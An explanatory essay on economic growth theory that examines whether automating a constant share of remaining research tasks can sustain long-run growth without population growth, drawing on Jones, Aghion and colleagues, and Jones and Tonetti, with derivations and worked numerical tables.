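# How Automating a Constant Share of Remaining Research Tasks Affects Research Effort and Long-Run Growth

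## How research effort drives growth when people do all the research

Long-run economic growth is the rise in output per person. In the United States, output per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for the past 150 years, which doubles it every 35 years. One large branch of growth theory explains this rise by new ideas, such as better machines and drugs, hardier crops, and cheaper ways of organizing work. Finding ideas takes research, and the number of people doing it has grown enormously. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built a model in which steady growth requires an ever-growing number of researchers. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, and in many rich countries women now have too few children to keep the population from shrinking. Whether automation can replace the growing number of researchers on which growth has depended is a question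 about how research effort produces growth.

### From researchers to growth

Unlike most goods, ideas are what economists call nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. Similarly, a firm can double its output by building a second factory from the same blueprint, with the same machines and number of workers. If the firm also improves the blueprint, output more than doubles. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas. The economist Paul Romer shared the 2018 Nobel Prize for working out what this implies for growth.

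Call the stock of ideas A and research effort E. The idea production function gives the rate at which new ideas arrive:

new ideas per year = A^phi × E^lambda

The exponent lambda accounts for duplicated research. If two laboratories race to the same discovery, twice the effort yields less than twice the ideas, and lambda is below 1. Lambda equals 1 when no effort is duplicated. The exponent phi describes how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries help, as the microscope helped biology, and negative if new ideas are harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

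Dividing both sides by A turns the left side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^lambda / A^(1 − phi)

Now suppose that A grows at a constant rate. The left side then stays the same from year to year, so the fraction on the right must stay the same too, and its top and bottom must grow at equal rates. A quantity raised to a power grows at the power times its own growth rate. Hence

lambda × growth rate of E = (1 − phi) × growth rate of A

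and, after rearranging,

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of E, where r = lambda / (1 − phi).

The number r measures the returns to research. When people do all the research, research effort E equals S, the number of researchers. S can grow faster than the population only while the share of people doing research is rising, and that share can't exceed 100 percent. In the long run, S therefore grows at the rate of population growth, n, and the growth rate of ideas settles at r × n. This is the central result of Jones (1995), *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. The literature calls this semi-endogenous growth because growth comes from research, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. The relevant population is that of all the countries that contribute ideas, since a country like Luxembourg also grows through discoveries made elsewhere.

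In this model, a single large increase in research raises the growth rate of ideas only temporarily. Suppose lambda = 1 and phi = −2, which are roughly the values for the US economy, and ideas grow at a steady 1 percent a year. If the number of researchers suddenly doubles and then resumes its old growth rate, the growth rate of ideas jumps to 2 percent. As the stock of ideas rises faster, further ideas become harder to find, and by Jones's calculation growth falls halfway back to 1 percent after about 14 years. In the long run, the stock of ideas is permanently 26 percent larger than it would have been without the doubling. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

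Growth slows if the number of researchers stays constant. Jones (2021), the working-paper version of the same review, solves the equation for any history of research effort. With the values above and a starting growth rate of 1 percent, the solution implies that growth falls to 0.5 percent after 33 years and to 0.25 percent after a century. Researchers never stop finding new ideas, but growth is no longer exponential. Anything that replaces growth in the research workforce has to prevent this decline.

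### The evidence against constant growth from constant research

Romer's 1990 model avoids this decline by setting phi equal to 1, so the term A^(1 − phi) drops out and the growth rate is just E^lambda. A fixed number of researchers then produces exponential growth indefinitely, and doubling that number makes growth permanently faster. If the population keeps growing, growth should keep accelerating.

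Jones rejected the model because the economy's growth rate had not risen since the Second World War, even though the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. Part of this increase came from population growth, but Jones (2002) also reports that the share of US workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than three quarters of one percent. A second paper from 1995, which Jones summarizes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, generalized the argument. If a lasting change in some variable causes a lasting change in growth, and growth shows no lasting change, then either the variable never changed much or something else offset its effect. Research effort had changed a great deal, and it would be a strange coincidence if something else had offset its effect exactly.

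*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) also examines individual technologies, because economy-wide figures could mislead if, for example, much research goes into new products while research on each existing product stays constant. For each technology, it divides the growth rate of productivity by the effective number of researchers working to raise it. This ratio, called research productivity, would be constant if phi and lambda were both 1. The best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That number grew at a steady 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2010, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen by the same factor.

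The same calculation also shows research effort rising and research productivity falling for corn, cotton, soybeans and wheat, for deaths from cancer and heart disease, and in data on individual firms. How fast productivity falls varies a lot. With lambda at 1, the value of 1 − phi is about 0.2 for Moore's law (r = 5), about 3 for the US economy as a whole (r = 1/3), and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans (r of about 0.15). Most of what follows relies on the economy-wide value of r.

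The economist Philip Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, relays an objection that Aghion and others raised to the case studies in 2025. Entrepreneurs may drop a product once improving it becomes too hard and turn to a new one with more room for improvement. Research productivity would then fall for every product followed over time, while the economy as a whole could keep growing with a constant number of researchers. The objection is right that falling productivity within products does not by itself establish falling productivity across all of them. Trammell nevertheless attributes most of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort to ideas becoming harder to find.

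### Why growth may fall to 0.3 percent a year

If long-run growth equals r × n, then with r = 1/3 and population growth of 1 percent a year, income per person grows only 0.3 percent a year and takes more than two centuries to double. Past growth of 2 percent a year seems to contradict this formula, and Jones responds by splitting US growth since the 1950s into its sources.

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | How long it can last |
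|---|---|---|
| More schooling per worker | 0.5 | Until people spend as much of their lives in school as they are willing to |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | Until the share stops rising |
| Better allocation of talent and capital | 0.3 | Until nothing is left to reallocate |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | Until the share stops rising |
| Population growth | 0.3 | As long as the population grows |

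Schooling rose by slightly under one year per decade through the twentieth century, and a year of schooling raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 percent, which gives the half point in the first row. The figure for better allocation is rough and rests mainly on a study of the gains from declining discrimination against women and Black Americans. Subtracting these items leaves 1 percentage point for the growth of ideas, which Jones divides between population growth and rising research intensity by assuming that r is 1/3.

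More than 80 percent of past growth thus came from changes that can happen only once. Schooling has already begun to level off, and Americans born in recent decades seem to get slightly less than the 14 years that those born in the 1970s received. This does not show when growth will slow, and Jones allows that some of the trends could continue for another 50 or even 100 years.

The 0.3 percent estimate depends on the value of r, which is uncertain. Growth in ideas of 1 percent a year is compatible with a low r and fast-growing research effort, or with a high r and slow-growing effort, and official statistics probably miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. Jones mentions two estimates of the returns to scale that r represents, both based on past migrations. The estimate from European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 is 0.7 to 1.3, and the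 one from the resettlement of Germans after the Second World War is 0.89. An r of 0.9 would triple the long-run growth rate, to 0.9 percent. But these studies compare regions, and a region can gain by drawing activity away from its neighbors, which adds nothing to the total. The higher values are also hard to reconcile with the growth of research employment, which has been 3 or 4 percent a year. With an r of 0.9, that should in time have produced about 3 percent annual growth in ideas, three times the rate in the growth accounting.

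Growth in research employment has begun to slow. In the United States, it fell from 3.4 percent a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1 percent between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent. If China and Russia are included, it fell only from 3.2 to 3.0 percent, though it is unclear how much Chinese research in those years advanced the frontier and how much was catching up with it.

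Population growth is the only item in the table that could last forever, and it may not. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average between 2015 and 2020, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. If the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. With phi = −2 and lambda = 1 again, if ideas grow by 1 percent a year today and the research workforce shrinks by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas will never rise more than 59 percent above its present level. Jones worked out this case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) and found that living standards stagnate while the population dwindles toward zero. The stock of ideas also approaches a finite limit under Romer's assumption that phi = 1.

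Drawing more people into research could postpone the slowdown in growth. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people work as researchers, and in 2016 women made up less than 12 percent of American inventors. As China, India and other countries grow richer, the world's research workforce could expand three- or sevenfold. With r = 1/3, that would eventually raise income per person by 44 or 91 percent, perhaps adding 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth for a century. This gain is large, but it would raise the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate.

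Improving researchers' skills probably can't replace growth in their number. A researcher with 20 years of education outperforms an unschooled one by some constant factor, and the next generation, with the same 20 years of education, has the same advantage. For skill to grow exponentially, people whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much per hour of study, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do. Population can grow exponentially because people reproduce in proportion to their number. A substitute for population growth would have to increase research effort by a constant percentage every year, without limit.

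### Research as a set of tasks

Whether machines could do that depends on how they combine with the people who remain. The standard model comes from the economist Joseph Zeira, who in 1998 described production as a list of tasks. People do each task until it is automated, after which one unit of capital (machines and equipment) can do the work of one unit of labor. In Zeira's version, output is the product of the amounts of all tasks, each raised to a power that reflects its weight. If w is the combined weight of the automated tasks, long-run growth in output per person equals productivity growth divided by 1 − w. Raising w from one third to one half would therefore increase growth by a third, say from 1.5 to 2 percent a year. Capital's share of income would also rise from one third to one half.

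Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, yet for most of the twentieth century neither growth nor capital's share of income rose much. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain this by changing one assumption, how easily one task can replace another. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, sigma. Aghion and colleagues set sigma below 1, whereas Zeira's product formula is equivalent to setting it at 1.

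Moving house shows the difference. Suppose that packing takes four hours and driving the van takes another four. A machine that packs ten times as fast cuts the move from eight hours to four hours and 24 minutes. A machine that packs instantly cuts it to four hours, and no further improvement in packing will ever save another minute. In general, with X1, X2 and so on for the amount of each task and all tasks of equal weight,

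output = [X1^((sigma − 1)/sigma) + X2^((sigma − 1)/sigma) + …]^(sigma/(sigma − 1))

The house move corresponds to sigma = 1/2 if X1 and X2 are the speeds of packing and driving. The inner exponent is then −1, so the formula adds 1/X1 and 1/X2, the hours spent packing and driving.

For every sigma below 1, the inner exponent is negative. As one task becomes abundant, its term in the sum shrinks toward zero, and only the scarce tasks limit output. Every task is essential, in the sense that output falls to zero if any task does. At sigma = 1, a shortage of one task still reduces output, but enough of the others can always make up for it. Above 1, production can do without some tasks entirely. Aghion and colleagues call the case below 1 a "weak link" production function, because the tasks that are hardest to improve limit output. This case also accounts for the history, because as machines make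 the automated goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, which offsets the growing number of automated tasks.

Research also consists of tasks, and machines already do some of them. DNA sequencers read genomes, and computers do calculations that clerks once did by hand. Research effort E is therefore the combined output of the tasks people do and the tasks machines do, rather than simply the number of researchers, S. When sigma is below 1, adding machines cannot raise E beyond a limit set by the tasks people still do. But each newly automated task frees researchers to work on the remaining ones, which raises that limit. Aghion and colleagues found that this alone can keep E growing exponentially when S is constant.

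## Automating a constant share of the remaining tasks: the Aghion, Jones and Jones model

Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks, and the researchers who did them move to the other half. Each remaining task then has twice as many people as before. If machines then take over half of the remaining tasks, the number of people per task doubles again, even though the total number of researchers has not grown. Aghion and colleagues worked out how fast research effort grows if this process continues at a steady rate.

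### Spreading machines and researchers over the tasks

In the model, research is a long list of equally important tasks. Machines do a share b of the list, and people do the remaining share, m = 1 − b. One researcher can do one unit of any task, and one machine can do one unit of any automated task. The formula from the house move example combines the tasks into research effort, E, with sigma below 1 and each task weighted by its share of the list. If people do every task, E equals the number of researchers, S.

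Because the tasks are alike, and plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another, the best plan is to spread everything evenly. If the whole list has length 1, K machines spread over a share b come to K/b per task, and S researchers spread over a share m come to S/m. Research effort is then

E = [b × (K/b)^((sigma − 1)/sigma) + m × (S/m)^((sigma − 1)/sigma)]^(sigma/(sigma − 1))

Each share appears twice. The first m is there because people do fewer tasks, and the second because each of those tasks now has more people. Multiplying m by (1/m)^((sigma − 1)/sigma) gives m^(1/sigma), and the same step works for b. Moving both terms inside the powers gives

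E = [(b^(−1/(1 − sigma)) × K)^((sigma − 1)/sigma) + (m^(−1/(1 − sigma)) × S)^((sigma − 1)/sigma)]^(sigma/(sigma − 1))

(The published chapter writes the exponent (sigma − 1)/sigma as rho and in one place prints the condition on it with the wrong sign. Rho has to be negative, as Jones notes in a corrected copy.)

Automation now appears as two multipliers, one on machines and one on researchers. As b rises and m falls, the multiplier on researchers grows without limit, while the multiplier on machines shrinks. With sigma = 0.5, the multiplier on machines is 4 when they do half the tasks, 1.2 when they do 90 percent, and 1 when they do everything. Aghion and colleagues call this surprising, since one might have expected automation to make machines more productive. Automation lets machines do more tasks but leaves fewer machines for each one, and the second effect is larger when sigma is below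 1. Researchers are left with fewer tasks but have more people for each one, and again the second effect is larger. If sigma were above 1, automation would raise the multiplier on machines and lower the one on researchers.

Automating one more task spreads capital more thinly, but it still raises research effort as long as the number of machines per automated task, K/b, is larger than the number of people per human task, S/m. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe this dilution as an advantage, because capital that covers more tasks is a better complement to labor.

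How much machines can add is easiest to see with sigma = 0.5, where the formula reduces to

E = 1 / (b²/K + m²/S)

Take 100 researchers, and let machines do half the tasks. With 100 machines, effort equals that of 200 researchers working without machines. With 1,000 machines it equals that of 364, and with 10,000 machines that of 396. More machines bring effort ever closer to 400 but never past it, because the first term in the denominator shrinks toward zero while the second stays put. If machines do 90 percent of the tasks, the same 100 researchers have a ceiling of 10,000. For any sigma below 1, the ceiling is

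E = S × m^(−1/(1 − sigma))

and effort approaches it as machines become abundant. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same ceiling for research on AI itself, with computing power in place of machines.

### Why effort grows faster than the number of researchers per task

Automation raises research effort by more than it raises the number of researchers per remaining task, S/m. At b = 0.5, each remaining task has twice as many researchers as it had without automation, but effort is four times as high. At b = 0.9, each has ten times as many researchers, and effort is a hundred times as high.

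Suppose a research project has two stages, experiments followed by analysis. A hundred researchers are split equally between the stages, and each stage takes a year. Now a computer does the analysis instantly. If the 50 analysts go home, the project takes one year instead of two, because only the experiments take time. If the analysts instead learn to run experiments, that stage has 100 people instead of 50 and takes six months. The laboratory then finishes four projects in the time it used to take to finish one. Automating the analysis doubles the laboratory's speed, and moving the analysts to experiments doubles it again.

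With ten equal stages, nine of them automated, each of these factors is ten, for a total of 100. In general, the multiplier on researchers splits into

m^(−1/(1 − sigma)) = m^(−1) × m^(−sigma/(1 − sigma))

The first factor is the concentration of researchers on fewer tasks. The second is the gain from removing weak links, because automated tasks no longer hold back the rest. The two factors are equal only at sigma = 0.5, as in the project. The second factor shrinks as sigma falls and disappears at sigma = 0. Effort then depends only on the scarcest task, so automating the others doesn't increase it until more people work on the scarcest one.

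Jones and Tonetti (2026) in effect calculate the second factor alone in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at 95 percent of tasks while the labor on the other 5 percent stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of 20^(sigma/(1 − sigma)), which is only 3.6 at their preferred sigma of 0.3. Moving all the workers to the remaining tasks would multiply output by another 20, for a total factor of 72. So when sigma is low, most of the gain from automation depends on workers changing tasks.

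The total is very sensitive to sigma. The table compares effective research effort when machines are abundant with that of the same number of researchers working without machines.

| sigma | Effort when machines do half the tasks | Effort when machines do 90 percent | Yearly growth in effort if machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 10 times | 1 percent |
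| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times | 1.4 percent |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 2 percent |
| 0.61 | 5.9 times | 367 times | 2.6 percent |

Tadepalli uses the value 0.61 for AI research. Jones and Tonetti base their value on studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers, which mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Firms can also automate more tasks when machines get cheaper, so these estimates can overstate how easily one task substitutes for another, and the true sigma should be lower. The evidence comes from the production of goods and services, and research could be different. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a reason to expect weak links in research too. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

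### From a constant rate of automation to constant growth

So far b has been a fixed number. Now let machines take over a constant share theta of the remaining human tasks each year:

yearly change in b = theta × m

Since m is 1 − b, whatever b gains m loses, and

yearly change in m = −theta × m

The human share therefore shrinks exponentially at rate theta. It gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. The number of researchers per remaining task, S/m, grows at theta plus the growth rate of S. Effective research effort is S times m^(−1/(1 − sigma)), and by the earlier rule for powers the multiplier grows at theta/(1 − sigma). In the long run, when S grows at the rate of population growth n, it follows that

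growth rate of E = theta/(1 − sigma) + n

The growth rate of ideas is r times the growth rate of effort, as before, so

growth rate of ideas = r × (theta/(1 − sigma) + n)

Without automation, theta is zero and the formula reduces to r × n, the result from Jones's 1995 model. Automation adds a second source of growth in effort, and both sources have the same effect in the idea production function. Aghion and colleagues set lambda to 1, so r is 1/(1 − phi) in their model. If researchers duplicate each other's work, r is smaller, but the derivation is the same.

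A constant theta means that machines take over the same share of the remaining tasks each year, so the number of newly automated tasks falls over time. In the example in New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?*, that share is 2.3 percent. In the first year, machines take over 2.3 percent of the original tasks. After a century, people do only a tenth of the original tasks, and machines take over less than a quarter of a percent of the original tasks each year. This smaller amount contributes just as much to growth because it is the same proportion of what people still do. Going from 90 to 95 percent automation multiplies effort by as much as going from zero to 50 percent.

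For the same reason, long-run growth depends on the rate of automation, not on the share of tasks already automated. In the New Things Under the Sun example, the number of inventors grows by 0.7 percent a year and no task can make up for any other (sigma = 0). Labor per remaining task then grows by 3 percent a year and doubles every 23 years. Population growth alone would take a century to double it. Growth is equally fast whether machines do 1 percent of the tasks or 99 percent, because the tasks that people still do limit it throughout.

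In a second example, the number of researchers is constant (n = 0), phi = 0.5 and lambda = 1, so r = 2. Sigma is 0.5 and theta is 0.5 percent. Researchers per remaining task grow by 0.5 percent a year, effective effort by 1 percent and ideas by 2 percent. The human share of tasks halves about every 139 years. The table starts in a year when people do all the research and ideas already grow at their long-run rate. It sets every quantity except the human share to 1 in that year.

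| Year | Human share of tasks | Researchers per remaining task | Effective research effort | Stock of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 percent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 139 | 50 percent | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 277 | 25 percent | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 416 | 12.5 percent | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

With the same phi and constant workforce but no automation, growth starts at 2 percent, falls to 1 percent after a century and keeps falling. The stock of ideas in year 139 is then 5.7 times its initial size, compared with 16 times with automation. Fairly slow automation is thus enough to prevent the decline in growth that a constant research workforce would otherwise bring.

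If growth starts at some other rate, it takes a long time to reach 2 percent. In this example, once growth is near the long-run rate, the remaining gap halves only about every 70 years. The formula is therefore of little use for predicting growth in the first decades after automation begins or speeds up.

Phi affects whether research effort can reach its ceiling, as well as the size of r. Effort reaches its ceiling only if machines stay abundant, which with a constant population requires phi to be above zero. Otherwise, output and the stock of machines grow more slowly than the multiplier on researchers. At phi = −2, the value for the US economy as a whole, machines in the model eventually become too scarce for effort to reach its ceiling.

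Growth can continue even with a shrinking workforce if machines are abundant and theta/(1 − sigma) is larger than the rate at which the workforce shrinks. If the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year and sigma is 0.5, automating 0.5 percent of the remaining tasks a year keeps research effort constant, and faster automation makes it grow. Without automation, the stock of ideas would approach a ceiling.

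Automation rates in the rest of the economy can help show what values of theta might be realistic. Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, to list essential tasks in several American industries and judge how far each was automated at different dates. By their estimate, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. That works out to a theta of about 1.7 percent a year, with similar rates in each of the three periods. In the computer industry, theta was 4.2 percent a year between 1987 and 2017.

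If 1.7 percent of the remaining research tasks were automated each year and sigma were 0.3, effective effort would grow by about 2.4 percent a year without any new researchers. The number of American researchers has recently grown by 2.1 percent a year, so automation at this pace could replace that growth, again assuming abundant machines. But the 1.7 percent estimate relies on a language model's judgment of how automated work was in the past, for example in a car factory in 1957. Jones and Tonetti also test their results with half that rate, which would reduce the 2.4 percent to 1.2 percent. The figures also describe the production of goods and services, not research, so they show at most that a steady theta of this size is possible for a large group of tasks over seven decades.

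### The same result in the production of goods

Aghion and colleagues first derived the effect of a constant theta for ordinary production, where workers take the place of researchers and output takes the place of research effort. The algebra is the same as for research. Automation multiplies labor by m^(−1/(1 − sigma)), the multiplier grows at a constant rate, and output per person eventually grows at that rate too. They simulate an economy that starts with no automation and in which the multiplier grows by 2 percent a year. Over the following centuries, the share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent and growth settles to a steady rate.

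Capital's share of income rises from zero and levels off at about one-third. Workers still earn about two-thirds of income, even though they eventually do almost none of the tasks.

Two forces act on the ratio of capital's share to labor's share, which Aghion and colleagues write as

capital's share / labor's share = (b/m)^(1/sigma) × (K/L)^((sigma − 1)/sigma)

where L is the number of workers. Automation raises the first term, because capital earns income from more tasks. But the stock of capital per worker also grows, and when sigma is below 1 the second term falls as it does, because people spend a smaller share of their income on goods that machines make cheap. In the long run the two forces balance.

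Capital's final share of income depends on the ratio of capital to yearly output. That ratio settles at the investment rate divided by the sum of the growth and depreciation rates, and capital's share is the ratio raised to the power (sigma − 1)/sigma. If the economy invests 20 percent of output, capital depreciates by 5 percent a year and output grows by 2 percent a year, the capital stock settles at 2.9 times yearly output. With sigma = 0.5, capital then earns 35 percent of income. The automated share b does not appear in the calculation because it is already close to 1.

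If people do only 1 percent of the tasks but earn two-thirds of income, the economy spends about 200 times as much on each human task as on each automated one. Human work earns most of the income because it is scarce and essential. Agriculture and manufacturing become a smaller share of the economy as their products get cheaper. The automated share of GDP holds steady only because more tasks are continually being automated.

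American data give this some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 to 81 percent. Capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent over the same period. The share of income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, although computing power grew enormously. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that between 1950 and 2023 the productivity multiplier on labor grew by 2.3 percent a year, while the one on capital fell by 1.0 percent a year. A falling multiplier on capital is what one would expect if automation spreads capital over more and more tasks, and it would be very odd if technical progress simply meant better machines. In agriculture and the computer industry, however, the multiplier on capital rose, probably because machines improved fast enough to outweigh the effect of spreading them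 over more tasks.

Balanced growth in this version depends on two further conditions. The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out that theta must not be too high relative to investment, or capital cannot keep up with automation and its share of income approaches 100 percent. With the numbers above, the limit is a theta of 7.5 percent a year. Automation also has to be the only kind of technical progress. Aghion and colleagues call this too extreme, since people also invent better machines for tasks that machines already do. Growth can still be balanced if those improvements raise the productivity of capital at exactly the rate at which automation dilutes it, but that would be a coincidence. In another of their simulations, general productivity improves by 2 percent a year and automation proceeds at the speed that keeps capital's share constant. Growth then keeps rising for as long as automation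 continues.

The result for research does not require general productivity to stay constant, since ideas improve it. But Aghion and colleagues simplify the rest of the economy to obtain this result, by assuming that people produce all goods without machines. The two derivations are parallel, and neither describes an economy that automates both research and production.

### What the derivation takes for granted

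In the model all tasks are alike, and any researcher can switch from an automated task to a remaining one without losing productivity. In practice, if a machine takes over a chemist's analyses, the chemist may be less productive at designing experiments. If such losses are large, the factor m^(−1) overstates the gain from concentrating researchers on the remaining tasks. The model also assumes that automated tasks had employed a proportionate share of researchers. If automation mostly reaches tasks that employ few researchers, automating 1 percent of tasks frees less than 1 percent of researchers.

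Jones and Tonetti let tasks differ and assume instead that newly automated tasks use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. They cite Moravec's paradox, that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Work that people find hard takes them a lot of time, so automating it frees many workers. The argument is plausible for the calculations that clerks once did for scientists, but less clearly so for research as a whole, where some of the hardest work for people may also be the hardest for machines.

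Allowing tasks to differ also changes where the gain comes from. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The switch itself produces no gain, because the benefit of concentrating labor on fewer tasks exactly offsets the loss from spreading capital over more. The gain comes afterward, since machines improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do at their tasks. Aghion and colleagues get an immediate gain because they assume that machines are already plentiful when a task becomes automatable, so spreading them over more tasks reduces output only slightly. Both models give human labor the same multiplier, but growth in Jones and Tonetti's model depends on machines continuing to improve.

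The list of tasks is also fixed. Trammell and Korinek point out that technical progress has always created new work while automating old work, and that extrapolating from today's tasks may make full automation look closer than it is. If new research tasks appear that only people can do, the human share shrinks more slowly than theta implies. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by defining tasks broadly, so that a tractor with satellite navigation is a new way to till the soil rather than a new task. It is unclear whether this approach works for research, where a new instrument can let people ask questions that nobody could have asked before.

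Theta is set outside the model. Aghion and colleagues do not explain why anyone would automate a constant share of the remaining tasks every year, and they write that too little is known about automation to settle the assumptions behind such an explanation. They conclude only that ongoing automation could possibly make population growth unnecessary for exponential growth. In later slides about the chapter, they ask "Can automation replace population growth?" and answer "Maybe!" They add that automation in their setup happens to proceed at "just the right rate", and that population growth might turn out to be necessary to drive automation. If it is, a constant number of researchers could not keep theta constant, and the human share would no longer shrink fast enough to sustain exponential growth.

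## Automation that stops before people are out of research

The last section assumed that machines never stop taking over research tasks. They might stop, for instance because the remaining tasks need a person's hands or judgment. The human share m then stays at some level above zero, and researchers no longer concentrate on ever fewer tasks.

### A higher level of ideas, the same growth rate

Aghion and colleagues work out the simplest version, in which b rises once and then stays put. Research effort is still S × m^(−1/(1 − sigma)) when machines are abundant, but the multiplier is now a fixed number. Call it C. The growth rate of ideas is

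growth rate of A = (C × S)^lambda / A^(1 − phi)

C doesn't grow, so it has no effect on the long-run rate, and the growth of ideas returns to r × n. Setting the left side equal to r × n and solving for A shows what C does affect:

A = [(C × S)^lambda / (r × n)]^(1/(1 − phi))

If automation multiplies C by some factor, it eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by that factor to the power r. This is a level effect, like that of suddenly doubling the number of researchers. It holds even if machines are not abundant at the start, because in a growing economy the number of machines per researcher keeps rising until only people limit research.

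The result depends on both sigma and phi being below 1. A single rise in b makes growth permanently faster if phi equals 1, as in Romer's model, or if sigma equals 1, as in Zeira's.

Suppose people always keep 5 percent of research tasks, sigma is 0.5 and machines are unlimited. Research effort ends up 20² = 400 times as high as it would have been without automation. With r = 1/3, the stock of ideas ends up 400^(1/3), or about 7.4, times as high, which is equivalent to a century of growth at 2 percent a year. Afterward, if the population grows by 1 percent a year, the stock of ideas grows by 0.33 percent a year, the same rate as without automation. If people kept only 1 percent of the tasks, the stock of ideas would end up 22 times as high, and its growth would still return to 0.33 percent a year.

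Jones and Tonetti estimate how much productivity growth the United States would have lost if its businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at their actual pace at the tasks they already performed. At least 87 percent of the growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, because the tasks left to people would have remained weak links. With sigma at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is still at least 57 percent. These figures rely on the same language-model estimates of past automation used earlier.

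People disagree about whether any tasks will stay human forever. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep performing some tasks for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. It also predicts general-purpose robots by then, and says that the limits on growth after that will be mostly nonhuman, such as energy. In that case, people would no longer be a weak link, but others would remain, and growth would depend on how fast the supply of energy and other scarce inputs could expand.

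### Why a temporary boost can look permanent

A halt in automation would be hard to foresee. Suppose machines take over 3 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, so that after a century people still do 5 percent of all research tasks. In one case automation stops there, and in the other it continues. Both cases assume that sigma is 0.5, phi is −2, lambda is 1, population grows 1 percent a year and machines are again unlimited.

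| Year | Growth of ideas if automation stops in year 100 | Growth of ideas if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 percent | 0.3 percent |
| 25 | 1.1 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 50 | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 100 | 2.3 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 110 | 1.5 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 125 | 1.0 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 150 | 0.7 percent | 2.3 percent |
| 200 | 0.5 percent | 2.3 percent |

The two columns are identical for the first hundred years, so an economist in year 99 could not tell from growth data which case applies. After automation stops, growth falls by more than half within 25 years but takes centuries to return to 0.33 percent. The stock of ideas is 3.9 times its old path when automation stops and 6.5 times that path a century later.

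A gradual slowdown gives little more warning. Suppose machines keep taking over a constant share of the remaining tasks that they will ever be able to do, so that b approaches 95 percent without reaching it. When people still do half of all tasks, the human share is shrinking at 90 percent of the rate it would if machines could eventually do everything. That figure falls to 50 percent only when people do a tenth of the tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the whole economy, growth looks the same for about 75 years whether or not some tasks always require people.

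### How much faster a single field can go

Before asking about growth over centuries, one can ask how much AI would speed up research today on, say, a cancer drug. Benjamin Jones, who wrote the 2019 chapter with Aghion and Charles Jones, does this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). A laboratory has a fixed budget, D, and divides it between people and machines at given prices. Machines can do a share b of its tasks, and the laboratory uses them wherever they are cheaper. If k is the cost of one unit of work on an automated task, h the cost on a human task and Z the outcome the laboratory wants to improve, then

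progress per year = Z^phi × D / [b × k^(1 − sigma) + m × h^(1 − sigma)]^(1/(1 − sigma))

The denominator is an average cost per task. How far it falls depends on the share of tasks AI can do (b), AI's productivity at those tasks (higher productivity lowers k), and the strength of bottlenecks (a lower sigma gives expensive tasks more weight).

Two of these are hard to observe, but the share of the research budget that goes to machines, s, captures much of their effect. If machines become x times as productive and take over no new tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of

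[1 − s × (1 − x^(−(1 − sigma)))]^(−1/(1 − sigma))

In American and OECD statistics, about a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. With s = 1/3 and sigma = 0.5, machines that are ten times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast. A hundredfold improvement makes it 2.0 times as fast, and an infinite one 2.25 times. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", and in this model they diminish quickly. The first 1 percent improvement in machines speeds up progress by s percent, here a third of a percent. Each further improvement adds less, because the budget share of the improved tasks shrinks.

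Even a factor of 2.25 is too high for AI alone, because the nonhuman third of the budget also pays for microscopes, buildings and chemicals. If AI could do half of the nonhuman work, infinite intelligence would speed up progress by just 44 percent.

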